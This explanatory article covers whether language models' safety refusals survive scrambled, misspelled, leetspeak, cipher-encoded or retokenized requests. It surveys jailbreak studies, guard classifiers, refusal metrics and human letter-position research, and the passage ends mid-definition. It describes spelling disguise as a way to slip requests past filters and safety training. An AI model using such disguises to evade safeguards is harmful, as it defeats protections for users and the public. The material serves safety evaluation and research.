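# Do language models still refuse harmful requests when the spelling is scrambled or disguised?

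## Spelling disguises, safety training and how refusal is measured

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Most of the examples in that training have normal spelling, but users often mistype words, drop vowels or write digits for letters, sometimes on purpose to get a request past a filter. A capable model can read much of this text. But reading a request and refusing it are separate abilities, so a model that understands a misspelled request may still be less able to refuse it.

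*Orthographic obfuscation* means changing how a text is spelled or written while a reader can still recover its meaning. Researchers have no settled vocabulary for it. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found "noise", "typo" and "spelling mistake" used for much the same thing, while sociolinguists prefer "spelling variation" because the writer may have intended the spelling. Sorting the forms of obfuscation by what they change avoids most of this confusion over terms.

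### What each disguise changes

| What changes | Form | What happens to "penguin" |
|---|---|---|
| Letter order | Transposition: two letters trade places | pegnuin |
| Letter order | Internal scrambling, popularly "typoglycemia": the first and last letters stay, the rest move | pugnein |
| Letter identity | Wrong-key typo | pemguin |
| Letter identity | Leetspeak: digits or symbols stand in for letters | p3ngu1n |
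| Letter identity | Look-alike character | pеnguin, with a Cyrillic letter in place of the "e" |
| Letter presence | Dropped vowels | pngn |
| Letter presence | Added letters or spaces | penguiiin, pen guin |
| Token boundaries only | Retokenization: the text stays the same, but the model receives it in different pieces | penguin |

These changes destroy different information. *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (2017) contrasts swapping and scrambling, which loosen the order of the letters but add nothing false, with replacing a letter, which keeps the order but puts wrong information in one position. For example, "pugnein" has all seven letters of "penguin" but in the wrong order, while "pemguin" has six correct letters in their correct places. Some added characters are invisible. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of 68 small changes to text, includes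 zero-width spaces, which take up no room on the screen but still reach the model.

Spelling can be disguised only so far before the text becomes unreadable. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) distorts the sentence "Adversarial attacks are harmless" in ten ways. Removing the vowels gives "dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss", which most people can work out. Shuffling all the letters in each word, including the first and last, turns "Adversarial attacks" into "idaAasvrler tstkaac". Eger and Benz included that version for completeness and did not expect people to read it well.

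Ciphers, unlike misspellings, need an explicit decoding step. Moving each letter three places down the alphabet turns "penguin" into "shqjxlq", which nobody recognises on sight; a reader has to know the rule and apply it letter by letter. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 440 unsafe instructions with 20 rewritten versions of each, counts misspellings as a writing style, like slang, and the alphabet shift and Morse code as encodings. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) instead lists leetspeak beside Morse code. Leetspeak is close to the border between misspelling and encoding. "P3ngu1n" is easy to read, but a small model can misread a denser version. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) found that the model Mistral 7B took "573p-by-573p", leetspeak for "step-by-step", to mean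 an image measuring 573 by 573 pixels.

Ordinary users produce many of these forms without meaning to. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) lists four basic typing errors and their usual causes: a finger hits the neighbouring key (replacement), hits it along with the right one (insertion), misses a key (deletion), or strikes before the other hand has finished (transposition). The word "typo" thus covers changes to the order, identity and presence of characters. People also drop vowels out of habit from text messaging, and they can pick up look-alike or invisible characters when they copy text from one website to another. An odd spelling alone is therefore weak evidence of the writer's intent, and a developer cannot simply have the model refuse every misspelled request. Retokenization is an exception because it requires direct control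 over the tokens that enter the model. Users typing into a chat window do not have that control, since the service splits the text itself.

### Tokens, trained refusals and guards

Those pieces are *tokens*, the only input a language model receives. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model receives it, usually with an algorithm that merges frequent letter pairs. The tokenizer always cuts a given text the same way, and the result is called the *canonical tokenization*. For example, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 model cuts "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which spell the same word (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). Any sequence of vocabulary entries that spells out the text is a valid tokenization, and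 the number of valid tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measure how far a tokenization departs from the canonical one by its depth, the number of extra tokens it uses, so "penguin" in three pieces has depth 1.

Language models learn to refuse through training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large, varied body of text and picks up most of its abilities. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and, as part of *safety training*, to decline harmful ones. A common method has people or another AI system judge which of several answers to a prompt is better, then trains the model to make the preferred answer more probable. For harmful requests, the preferred answer has usually been a refusal. The model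 learns a tendency to refuse, not a list of forbidden words. Geh and colleagues describe this as moving probability from harmful answers to harmless ones, with the shift centred on the canonical tokenization.

Newer training sometimes aims for a safe partial answer instead of a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The training reward penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and otherwise favours helpfulness, so the model may give a partial answer that nobody could act on. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company also trained that model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

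A *guard classifier* is a system separate from the model's own tendency to refuse. It screens requests or answers for harmful content and can block an exchange whatever the main model would have done. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals and system-level classifiers as separate layers of protection. Anthropic describes the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that the two products are the same model and differ only in that Fable has the classifiers. Outside tests of a commercial chatbot may therefore measure the classifier and the model's refusals together, while tests of a downloaded model running without a classifier measure only the model's refusals.

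### Two rates that need not add up

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the *unsafe response rate* is the share that receive an answer judged harmful. The two rates don't always add up to 100 percent, though for plainly written requests they often nearly do.

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests in scrambled spelling. The model refuses 70, gives harmful answers to 10, and misreads the other 20, returning garbled text or answering a different question. The refusal rate is 70 percent and the unsafe response rate is 10 percent. The remaining 20 percent are neither refusals nor harmful answers, and the newer kind of safe partial answer can also fall outside both categories.

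Published studies classify those 20 answers differently. One common method searches each answer for stock phrases; *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) counts a refusal whenever "sorry", "unable to assist" or a similar expression appears. Garbled text contains none of these phrases, so a study that used this method and treated every non-refusal as a successful attack would report 30 successes. Xie and colleagues count any answer that gives no substantial help as a refusal, including nonsense, and would report 90 refusals from the same 100 answers. Wei and colleagues put such answers in a third category, "unclear".

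Maddula's experiment put harmful requests to five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and sorted the answers into harmful, safe, misread and indeterminate. With plain spelling, 22.9 percent of answers were harmful and 76.9 percent safe. With leetspeak and a few emoji, harmful answers fell to 2.4 percent, but safe ones also fell, to 60.4 percent, because the models misread 36.5 percent of the requests. Of the 343 requests that drew a harmful answer in plain spelling, 242 were misread in leetspeak and only 67 got a safe answer. A study that labelled answers only as refused or not refused could have reported a large gain in safety. The share of misreadings may be somewhat too high, because the automated judge chose that label more often than a human checker did. One model, Mistral 7B, gave most of the harmful answers across the whole experiment.

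Judging harm is no easier than judging refusal. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on attacks against language models and found that 23 did not define harm. They then ran eight automatic judges from this literature on the same 1,040 answers from two models. A human annotator had marked 4.2 percent of one model's answers and 5.0 percent of the other's as successful attacks, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. The eight judges agreed on all but 112 answers, but those 112 included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had marked as successful attacks. One moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable.

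Refusal and harm therefore need separate labels. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labels them separately. When a model given no special opening words failed to refuse an unsafe request, a classifier rated only 62 percent of its answers as harmful, and even that label covers answers that merely begin to comply or repeat the request. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of disguised or manipulative cyberattack prompts, against 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but these rates don't show how many of the remaining answers would have helped an attacker. A model can also reach a high refusal rate by refusing too much, so Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5 both how often its answers to harmful requests are harmless and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones.

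### The mismatched generalization hypothesis

Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model can read a disguised request yet fail to refuse it because of *mismatched generalization*. In their account, pretraining covers far more text, and far stranger text, than safety training does, so the model gains abilities that safety training never covered. When a request arrives in a form that only pretraining prepared it for, the model answers as if it had no safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same idea as overfitting, in which safety training uses limited data and what the model learns from it stays tied to the patterns in those data. Wei and colleagues also proposed a second explanation that does not depend on spelling, a conflict between the goals of being helpful and being safe.

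The hypothesis makes a prediction about where the danger lies. Leaving safe partial answers aside, the unsafe response rate is roughly a product:

unsafe response rate ≈ (chance that the model reads the request) × (chance that it does not refuse a request it has read)

In an example with invented numbers, a model reads every request in plain spelling and fails to refuse 2 percent of them, so its unsafe response rate is 2 percent. Under moderate disguise, it reads 90 percent of requests and fails to refuse 30 percent of those, which gives a rate of 27 percent. Under heavy disguise, it fails to refuse 60 percent of the requests it reads, but it reads only 5 percent, so the rate falls to 3 percent. If disguise weakens refusal before it prevents reading, the rate is highest under moderate disguise, where the model can still read the text but the text no longer resembles its safety training data.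 Plain spelling and heavy disguise look about equally safe on this measure, but the rate under heavy disguise is low because the model can't read most of the requests.

A model that gets better at reading disguised text can therefore become less safe. Wei and colleagues warned that larger models might widen the gap unless safety training extended to the same unusual inputs. Xie and colleagues' results with the alphabet-shift cipher fit that warning. Seven of the eight models they tested complied with fewer unsafe instructions in cipher than in plain text, and most models often answered encoded requests with nonsense. GPT-4o complied with more, 46 percent in cipher compared with 30 percent in plain text, possibly because it was better at working out what the cipher said. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a cipher changes text more drastically than a misspelling does, so the figures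 illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how a current model handles "pegnuin". If the hypothesis is right, ordinary typos should weaken refusals less than rare forms do, because they are more likely to appear in safety training data.

Most disguises can change what a request appears to mean. A scrambled word is a little ambiguous, so the model may have answered a more innocent reading of it. Retokenization rules out this explanation because it leaves every byte of the text unchanged, which is why Wolf and colleagues call it an especially clean version of mismatched generalization.

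## How human readers encode which letters a word has and where they stand

A text that spread online in September 2003 did much to popularize the idea that people read scrambled words without effort. It began "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy", and its anonymous author claimed that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last stay in place. Matt Davis, a language researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of nobody in the city doing such work, and later learned that the idea went back to a doctoral thesis from Nottingham.

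For the thesis *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, Rawlinson (1976) ran about 36 small experiments on adults and children. Many of them kept the first and last one or two letters of each word and either shuffled the rest or replaced them with x's. Comparing the two shows whether misplaced letters still help a reader. Rawlinson concluded that readers identify the middle letters largely independently of their position. In a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*, Rawlinson recalled that shuffling the middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' comprehension, and that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a full page.

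The 2003 text was easy to read, however. In the sentence that starts "The rset can be a toatl mses", 8 of the 15 words are intact, because words of up to three letters have too few interior letters to shuffle. These are mostly words like "the" and "and", which preserve the grammar and help the reader guess what comes next. Davis also pointed out that "porbelm" only swaps neighbouring letters, that "toatl" still sounds like "total", and that none of the scrambled words spells another word. A news sentence scrambled by the same rule is much harder to read: "Big ccunoil tax ineesacrs tihs yaer hvae seezueqd the inmcoes of mnay pneosenirs" (the last word is "pensioners"). Sometimes scrambling makes the original impossible to determine. "The sprehas had ponits and patles" could be "The sherpas had pitons and plates" or "The shapers had points and pleats".

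People can also understand a text without reading it at normal speed. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tracked the eye movements of 30 Durham University students as they read 80 sentences. About 40 percent of the words, all content words of five or more letters, had two neighbouring letters swapped.

| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
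|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, though half of them said there were a few words they had not understood. The true disruption to reading is probably greater than these figures indicate, as Rayner and colleagues noted, because most of the words in each sentence had normal spelling. The figures also cover only one swap per word, whereas the 2003 text allowed any reordering of the inner letters. Swapping letters that are farther apart, as in "pborlem", disrupts reading more than swapping neighbours, as in "porbelm". Swapping neighbours is more disruptive when the two letters belong to different meaningful parts of the word, so "susnhine" is harder to read than "sunhsine".

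### The transposed-letter effect

Most research on this subject uses single words. Its central finding is the *transposed-letter effect*, in which a nonword made by swapping two letters of a word resembles the word more than a nonword made by replacing the same two letters. For example, people confuse "jugde" with "judge" far more often than they confuse "jupte" with it, although both differ from "judge" in the third and fourth positions. The replacement nonword is an essential control because any change to two letters would make a word somewhat harder to recognise.

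One of the two main ways researchers measure the effect is the *lexical decision* task, in which people press one key if a string of letters is a word and another if it is not. The more a nonword resembles a word, the longer people take to reject it and the more often they accept it by mistake. Perea, Baciero and colleagues (2021), in *Do Grading Gray Stimuli Help to Encode Letter Position?*, gave 36 students this task with 120 pairs like "jugde", which swaps two letters of "judge", and "jupte", which replaces them. Each string stayed on the screen for up to two seconds. The students were much slower to reject the swapped versions and made more errors on them. The effect is large for this kind of experiment. Baciero, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Raeding with the fingres*, cite an earlier test in which sighted readers took 117.5 milliseconds longer over nonwords like "cholocate" than over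 controls like "chotonate", with an error rate 18.3 percentage points higher.

In *masked priming*, a distorted word appears so briefly that people hardly notice it, and the experimenter measures whether it speeds up their response to a normal word that follows. In one experiment, 120 students saw a row of hash marks, a lower-case prime for 40 milliseconds, more hash marks, and then a target in capitals, which they had to judge as a word or a nonword. With the target COURT, the prime was "judge", "jugde" or "judpe". Compared with unrelated primes of the same kind, intact words like "judge" sped up responses by 14.5 milliseconds and words with swapped letters like "jugde" by 11. Words with a replaced letter, like "judpe", sped them up by 3 milliseconds, which could easily be chance. "Jugde" shares almost no letters with "court", so it must have activated the meaning of "judge" and not only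 its spelling. In follow-up experiments, swapping the last two letters ("judeg") sped up responses by only 3 to 5 milliseconds, again within the range of chance. *The Overlap Model* (Gomez, Ratcliff and Perea, 2008) cites the link from "jugde" to "court" as evidence against models that give every letter an exact position.

### JUDGE, JUGDE and JUPTE in five models

A model of letter position needs a rule for scoring how closely a string of letters matches a stored word. The scores below compare the three strings with JUDGE. Each model has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

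| Model | JUDGE | JUGDE | JUPTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slots | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Overlap model, simplified | 1.91 | 1.63 | 1.15 |
| Open bigrams, all pairs | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Open bigrams, at most two letters between | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

The interactive activation model of 1981, which shaped most later models of word recognition, ties each letter to a numbered slot. JUGDE and JUPTE both match JUDGE in slots 1, 2 and 5, so the model treats them as equally similar to it, but the experiments show that they are not. A later scheme, which used groups of three neighbouring letters, did even worse. People confuse "trail" with "trial" more easily than with "train", but the scheme rates "train" as the closer match. It splits "trail" into five groups, counting the word's edges as characters, and "train" shares three of them while "trial" shares one.

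The **overlap model** of Gomez and colleagues has a slot for each letter position, but spreads a briefly seen letter across several slots. The spread follows a bell curve centred on the letter's true position, so part of the evidence for the D in JUDGE falls into the slots on either side. The model compares a briefly flashed string with one that stays on the screen, in which each letter lies entirely in its own slot. For each slot, it multiplies the share of a letter that falls there in one string by the share of the same letter in the other, then adds up the products.

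Suppose that every letter has a spread (a standard deviation) of one letter width. About 38.3 percent of its distribution then falls in its own slot and 24.2 percent in each neighbouring slot. JUDGE compared with itself scores 5 × 0.383, or 1.91. JUGDE scores 3 × 0.383 + 2 × 0.242, or 1.63, because J, U and E count in full and the two misplaced letters count less. JUPTE scores 3 × 0.383, or 1.15, because P and T contribute nothing.

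A second formula turns these scores into predictions about people. In the experiments, a string appeared for 60 milliseconds, a mask covered it, and the participant chose which of two alternatives had been there. The predicted chance of a correct choice is

p(correct) = (score of the right string)ᵃ / [(score of the right string)ᵃ + (score of the wrong string)ᵃ]

where the exponent *a* is fitted to the data and magnifies small differences. With an exponent of 4, near the low end of the fitted values, people who have just seen JUDGE should choose it over JUGDE 65 percent of the time and over JUPTE 89 percent of the time. Gomez and colleagues found the same pattern with five-letter nonwords. Participants chose correctly 57.6 percent of the time when the wrong alternative swapped the third and fourth letters, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and 76.8 percent when it replaced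 them.

The full model has a separate spread for each letter position. In the first experiment, the fitted spread rose from 0.40 letter widths for the first letter to 1.66 for the fourth, so about 78 percent of the first letter's distribution falls in its own slot, compared with only 24 percent of the fourth's. Across all 171 conditions in the experiments, predicted and observed accuracy correlated at 0.94. The model made some consistent errors, such as underestimating how often people noticed a single replaced letter. When the second letter was replaced, people noticed 77.7 percent of the time, while the model predicted 68.9 percent.

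Repeated letters cause more trouble because nothing in the model stops the single O in "mose" from counting towards both O's of "moose". *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition* (2026) calls this weakness leakage. Gomez and colleagues had to give strings with and without repeated letters different exponents to fit choices between them. Trifonova and Adelman (2022) found that repeated letters mattered in some tasks and not in others. A fixed measure of similarity can't produce that result by itself, so a model must also describe how people make each kind of decision.

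An **open bigram** is an ordered pair of letters that may have other letters between them. JUDGE contains ten: JU, JD, JG, JE, UD, UG, UE, DG, DE and GE. JUGDE has all of them except DG, which becomes GD, while JUPTE keeps only JU, JE and UE. In the original version of the model, by Jonathan Grainger and Walter van Heuven, a pair counts only if at most two letters separate its members, which excludes JE but hardly changes the comparison. This kind of model can explain why "jugde" looks like "judge" without assuming any error in perception, because swapping two neighbouring letters reverses only one pair.

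*How the brain encodes the order of letters in a printed word* (Whitney, 2001) added timing to this idea in a model called SERIOL. Letter units fire one after another from left to right, and the order of firing activates the bigrams. The bigrams for the first and second letters and for the first and last letters become the most active, so the model gives extra weight to a word's beginning and its outer letters.

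Reversed letters are a weak point of open-bigram models. The sequence XY activates the pair XY but not YX, as *A backwards glance at words* explains. A word whose interior is reversed can therefore keep every letter but lose nearly all of its inner pairs, so it should help very little as a prime. *Disentangling the Role of Deviant Letter Position on Cognate Word Processing* (Comesaña, Haro and colleagues, 2021) notes that backward primes, such as "ecaf" for "face", do help in Chinese and related languages, which these models have difficulty explaining.

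Colin Davis's *The Spatial Coding Model of Visual Word Identification* (2010) gives each letter one unit, whatever its position, and rejects both slots and letter pairs. The pattern of activity across the units represents the order of the letters. "Salt" and "slat" activate the same four units in slightly different patterns, whereas "scat" brings in a different unit. Davis's earlier SOLAR model used the same kind of code. On a scale where a perfect match is 1, SOLAR gives 0.87 to a five-letter string with two inner neighbours swapped and 0.80 to one with a single letter replaced. The score is also 0.80 when the replaced letter is the first, although people notice that change much more readily. Gomez and colleagues report that subtracting 0.3 whenever the first letters differ raised the correlation between SOLAR's scores and their data from 0.66 to as much as 0.90. SOLAR therefore handled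 swaps better than the original correlation suggested, and its main shortcoming was that it didn't account for the special role of the first letter.

Gomez and colleagues also compared the models on data from 1987 that none of them had been fitted to. The overlap model, with just two settings averaged from the newer experiments, correlated with people's errors at 0.85. The correlations were 0.60 for SERIOL, 0.55 for open bigrams and 0.52 for SOLAR. This comparison tests only the letter code in each model, so it is not enough to rule out any of them.

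**The noisy channel.** Dennis Norris and Sachiko Kinoshita treat reading as inference from unreliable evidence. The reader gathers noisy information about which letters are present and where they are, and works out which word most probably produced it:

probability of a word, given the evidence ∝ (probability of that evidence if the word is there) × (how common the word is)

"Jugde" is good evidence for "judge" because a reader could confuse the two by making a small error about letter order, while confusing "jupte" with "judge" would require misidentifying two letters. Readers become more certain of letter positions as they gather more evidence, so swapped letters should be most confusing when the word is seen only briefly.

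Because of the second factor, a reader can mistake a rare word for a common one even after seeing its letters in the right order. Suppose a glimpse shows the true order 90 percent of the time and swaps the middle two letters 10 percent of the time, and "salt" is 20 times as common as "slat". If a reader correctly glimpses "slat", the odds are still 20 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.9 in favour of "salt", a probability of 69 percent. The overlap model has no vocabulary, so it can't produce this kind of error without an added bias. Gomez and colleagues observed a similar error when they flashed a nonword and offered as the alternative a real word with the third and fourth letters swapped. Participants chose correctly only 45.7 percent of the time, less often than if they had guessed. However, the noisy-channel account shares the overlap model's problem with repeated letters, because it also lets evidence for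 a letter in one position count towards other positions.

### Letter identity and words written with digits

All these scores are calculated as if the reader had already identified the letters. Leetspeak and look-alike characters interfere with that identification. Under a strict letter code, "judg3" has four correct letters and one wrong one, the same as "judgx", although a "3" looks a little like an "E".

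Wrong letters generally slow reading much more than misplaced ones. Rayner and colleagues summarise a 1975 experiment in which readers took twice as long over text whose inner letters had been replaced by similar shapes, as in "pncblem" for "problem", and three times as long when the replacements looked different, as in "prkylem". Dissimilar letters at the beginning of the word ("fyoblem") made reading take four times as long. The worst letter swaps in their own study cut reading speed by about a third. Replacements therefore slow reading less when they look like the original letters, as leetspeak substitutions are meant to.

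In 2008, Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras used masked priming to test how people read words in which digits replace some letters. They flashed a string such as "M4T3R14L" just before the target MATERIAL. People recognised the target faster than after a string with digits that don't resemble the missing letters, and nearly as fast as after the intact word. Letter-like symbols had a similar effect. The visual system apparently treats a "4" as an A when the surrounding letters support that reading, before the reader can deliberately decode it. A language model that receives only text can't see that the shapes are similar, so it has to learn from examples that a "4" can stand for an A.

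This result concerns single words in which most of the consonants are intact. It doesn't show that people can read a dense page of leetspeak at normal speed, particularly where one digit could stand for several letters. Still, the effect is strong enough that experimenters guard against it. For an experiment on strings of symbols, Massol, Duñabeitia and colleagues replaced two symbols from earlier studies because they looked too much like letters (*Evidence for Letter-Specific Position Coding Mechanisms*, 2013).

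### First letters, last letters and differences between readers

The first letter has an advantage in nearly every kind of test. In the first experiment by Gomez and colleagues, participants rejected 90.6 percent of strings with the first two letters swapped, compared with 57.6 percent of those with the third and fourth swapped. The advantage is partly visual, because neighbouring letters interfere with each other and a letter at the edge of a word has a neighbour on only one side. Readers also see the middle of a short word better when their eyes are fixed on it. Comesaña and colleagues describe the result as a W-shaped curve, with accuracy highest for the first, middle and last letters.

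Evidence that the last letter has an advantage over the inner letters is less consistent. Gomez and colleagues found no such advantage when they showed the string for 60 milliseconds. They cite Whitney's observation that, in earlier work, the advantage appeared when people saw the string for 75 milliseconds or more but not when they saw it for 50 or less. In ordinary reading, where people look at a word for around a quarter of a second, swapping letters at the end of a word slows reading more than twice as much as swapping letters inside it. The old rule about keeping the first and last letters in place is therefore a reasonable guide to which changes do the least harm, though the first letter matters more.

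Skilled adult readers differ little in how they handle swapped letters. Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, tracked the eye movements of 100 adults as they read sentences containing a target word such as "monkey". Until the reader's gaze reached the target, the screen showed either the word itself, a version with two letters swapped ("mnokey") or a version with the same two letters replaced ("mrekey"). The swapped version disrupted reading less than the replaced one, and participants' scores on tests of spelling, vocabulary, reading and memory predicted very little of the variation in this effect. The participants were students and staff at one university, with an average age of about 20 and no known reading difficulties, so a wider sample might show larger differences.

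Studies of children disagree about how this tolerance develops. Gomez and colleagues cite work in which beginning readers confuse swapped letters more than adults do, and they suggest that children have a larger spread of position in the overlap model. In a study of Catalan sixth graders that Lee and colleagues review, children who were better at sounding out nonwords were less likely to take "mohter" for "mother". But in a study that followed German children from grade 2 to grade 4, replaced letters disrupted the children more as their knowledge of spelling grew, while swapped letters did not significantly disrupt them at any level. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that position coding becomes more flexible with experience. The two sets of results need not conflict, since a child can become better at rejecting a misspelled word and also quicker to use its letters at first glance.

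### Perception or a later code for words

The models differ in how they explain readers' tolerance for swapped letters. In the overlap and noisy-channel models, it comes from uncertainty about position, which should affect any row of objects. Baciero and colleagues place spatial coding in the same group. In open-bigram models, the tolerance comes from a code that people acquire when they learn to read.

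The transposed-letter effect persists when readers get clearer information about letter position, which counts against a purely perceptual account. Perea and colleagues printed each letter of a string in a darker grey than the one before, so that the shading also gave the order. The effect was as large as with uniform grey, though readers may have ignored the shading, which slowed their responses to real words. Perea and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which highlighting the critical letters reduced the effect but still left a difference of 109 milliseconds. When the letters appeared one at a time, for 200 milliseconds each, the difference was 75 milliseconds.

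In some tasks, swapping two neighbouring characters has a larger effect when they are letters than when they are digits or symbols. Massol and colleagues showed 32 people a string of six characters for 300 milliseconds, followed by a second string, and asked whether the two were the same. People wrongly answered "same" 52.3 percent of the time when two neighbouring consonants had been swapped, compared with 19.5 percent when two other consonants had replaced them. That difference of 32.8 percentage points was larger than the difference for digits (21.9 points) or symbols (16.0). General uncertainty about position could explain this only if it were greater for letters than for other characters, and other evidence suggests that people locate letters, if anything, more precisely. Knowledge of particular words can't explain the result either, because the strings were not words. *Transposed letter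 priming of prelexical orthographic representations* supports this point, as it reports equally large priming effects for words and nonwords. However, a 2010 experiment that made the same kind of comparison using masked priming found similar effects for letters, digits and symbols, so the larger effect for letters depends on the task.

In *Effects of horizontal displacement and inter-character spacing on transposed-character effects*, Massol and Grainger (2022) propose that both mechanisms operate. In their account, an early visual stage records characters at uncertain locations, and a later stage encodes their order, with open bigrams available only for letters. Shifting the second string sideways increased the difficulty caused by swaps for letters, digits and symbols alike, as expected if the early stage is noisy. Wider spacing between characters also increased this difficulty, but reliably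 only for letters and on only one of the study's measures, so the evidence for the later stage is weaker here than in the 2013 experiment.

Braille readers feel letters one after another, so they can be used to test whether tolerance for swapped letters depends on vision. An early experiment found no transposed-letter effect in braille when the swapped letters had another letter between them, as in "cholocate", and the researchers concluded that sighted readers' tolerance came from vision. Baciero and colleagues repeated the test with neighbouring letters. Twelve fluent braille readers correctly rejected 97.7 percent of nonwords with replaced letters but only 83.9 percent of those with swapped letters. The difference in response times, 114 milliseconds out of more than three seconds, was too uncertain to count as an effect. Listeners similarly confuse words when neighbouring sounds are swapped,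 but not when the sounds are further apart. Baciero and colleagues conclude that some uncertainty about order is common to all the senses, and that it extends over a shorter distance when the input arrives piece by piece.

The effect also appears in Chinese, which is written without letters. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Character Transposition Effect and Locus in Chinese Word Recognition*, tested 56 second graders with two-character words such as 西瓜 ("watermelon"). The children had more difficulty rejecting the reversed form 瓜西 than a pair of unrelated characters. A second experiment, with 97 other children, showed the words to the left or right of where the child was looking, so that they reached the opposite half of the brain first. The researchers expected a larger effect for words on the left if it arose in perception, and for words on the right if it arose in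 retrieving the word. They found no significant difference. Earlier studies had found a larger effect on the left for Korean syllables and mainly on the right for Spanish letters. A Chinese character usually has a meaning of its own, so reversing two of them is more like reversing the parts of "sunshine" than swapping two of its letters. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about how people read "jugde".

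## What a changed spelling does to a model's tokens

A person who reads "gadren" sees all six letters of "garden", with two swapped. A language model receives only tokens, and it looks up a vector for each one, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The vector for "garden" doesn't list the word's letters, so the model has to learn from its training data that the tokens "garden" and "ga" share letters. How much a misspelling changes the model's input therefore depends on how the tokenizer splits the misspelled word.

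### Byte-pair encoding

Many tokenizers, including those of the GPT, Llama and Qwen models, use an algorithm called *byte-pair encoding*. The algorithm builds a vocabulary by starting with single symbols, merging the most frequent pair of neighbours in a training text into a new symbol, and repeating this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026, *TokSuite*).

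Suppose the training text contains "garden" five times, "gas" four times, "bird" three times, "pen" twice and "regard" once. The algorithm counts how often each pair of adjacent symbols occurs, merges the most frequent pair everywhere it appears, and then counts again.

| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g + a | 10 | r + d (9) |
| 2 | r + d | 9 | e + n (7) |
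| 3 | e + n | 7 | ga + rd (6) |
| 4 | ga + rd | 6 | rd + en (5) |
| 5 | gard + en | 5 | ga + s (4) |

The tokenizer keeps these five merges in order. To cut a new word, it splits the word into single characters and applies each merge in turn wherever the pair occurs. (Assume that the vocabulary also includes the digits. Most real tokenizers can fall back on single bytes, so they can represent any character.)

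| After the merge | garden | gadren | g4rd3n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | g a r d e n | g a d r e n | g 4 r d 3 n |
| g + a | ga r d e n | ga d r e n | g 4 r d 3 n |
| r + d | ga rd e n | ga d r e n | g 4 rd 3 n |
| e + n | ga rd en | ga d r en | g 4 rd 3 n |
| ga + rd | gard en | ga d r en | g 4 rd 3 n |
| gard + en | garden | ga d r en | g 4 rd 3 n |
| Number of tokens | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Swapping two inner letters of "garden" slows readers only a little, but the result, "gadren", has no tokens in common with the original. The second merge requires "r" followed by "d", and the swap reverses them. The fourth and fifth merges depend on the second, so they can't happen either.

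How much a misspelling changes a word's tokens depends on the tokenizer's list of merges, and has little to do with how similar the two spellings look. With this toy tokenizer, swapping the last two letters of "garden" gives three tokens (gard, n, e), while swapping the d and e gives five (ga, r, e, d, n). But swaps at the end of a word slow human readers more than swaps inside it.

Real tokenizers also use rules besides learned merges. GPT-2's tokenizer splits text wherever letters meet digits before it merges anything, so it breaks a leetspeak word at every digit regardless of the merges it has learned. Common misspellings can remain a single token. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer trained on web pages full of "teh" may well have a token for it, while one trained on edited text probably won't.

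Light misspelling adds few tokens to a whole text. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) tested 110 pairs of clean and misspelled prompts and found that typos lengthened the input by 8 percent under GPT-2's tokenizer. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) found that a typo rate of 40 percent lengthened the input to BERT, an older language model, by 29 to 30 percent. Some filters check for this extra length.

### The same text in different tokens

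A misspelling changes both the text and its segmentation, so a model's reaction to "gadren" could be due to either. Retokenization changes only the segmentation. In the notation of Wolf and colleagues, V is the vocabulary and x is a text, and the valid tokenizations of x are all the token sequences that decode to it:

T(x) = { (t₁, …, tₖ) : every tᵢ is in V, and t₁t₂…tₖ = x }

One member of this set is the canonical tokenization, and depth measures the distance from it:

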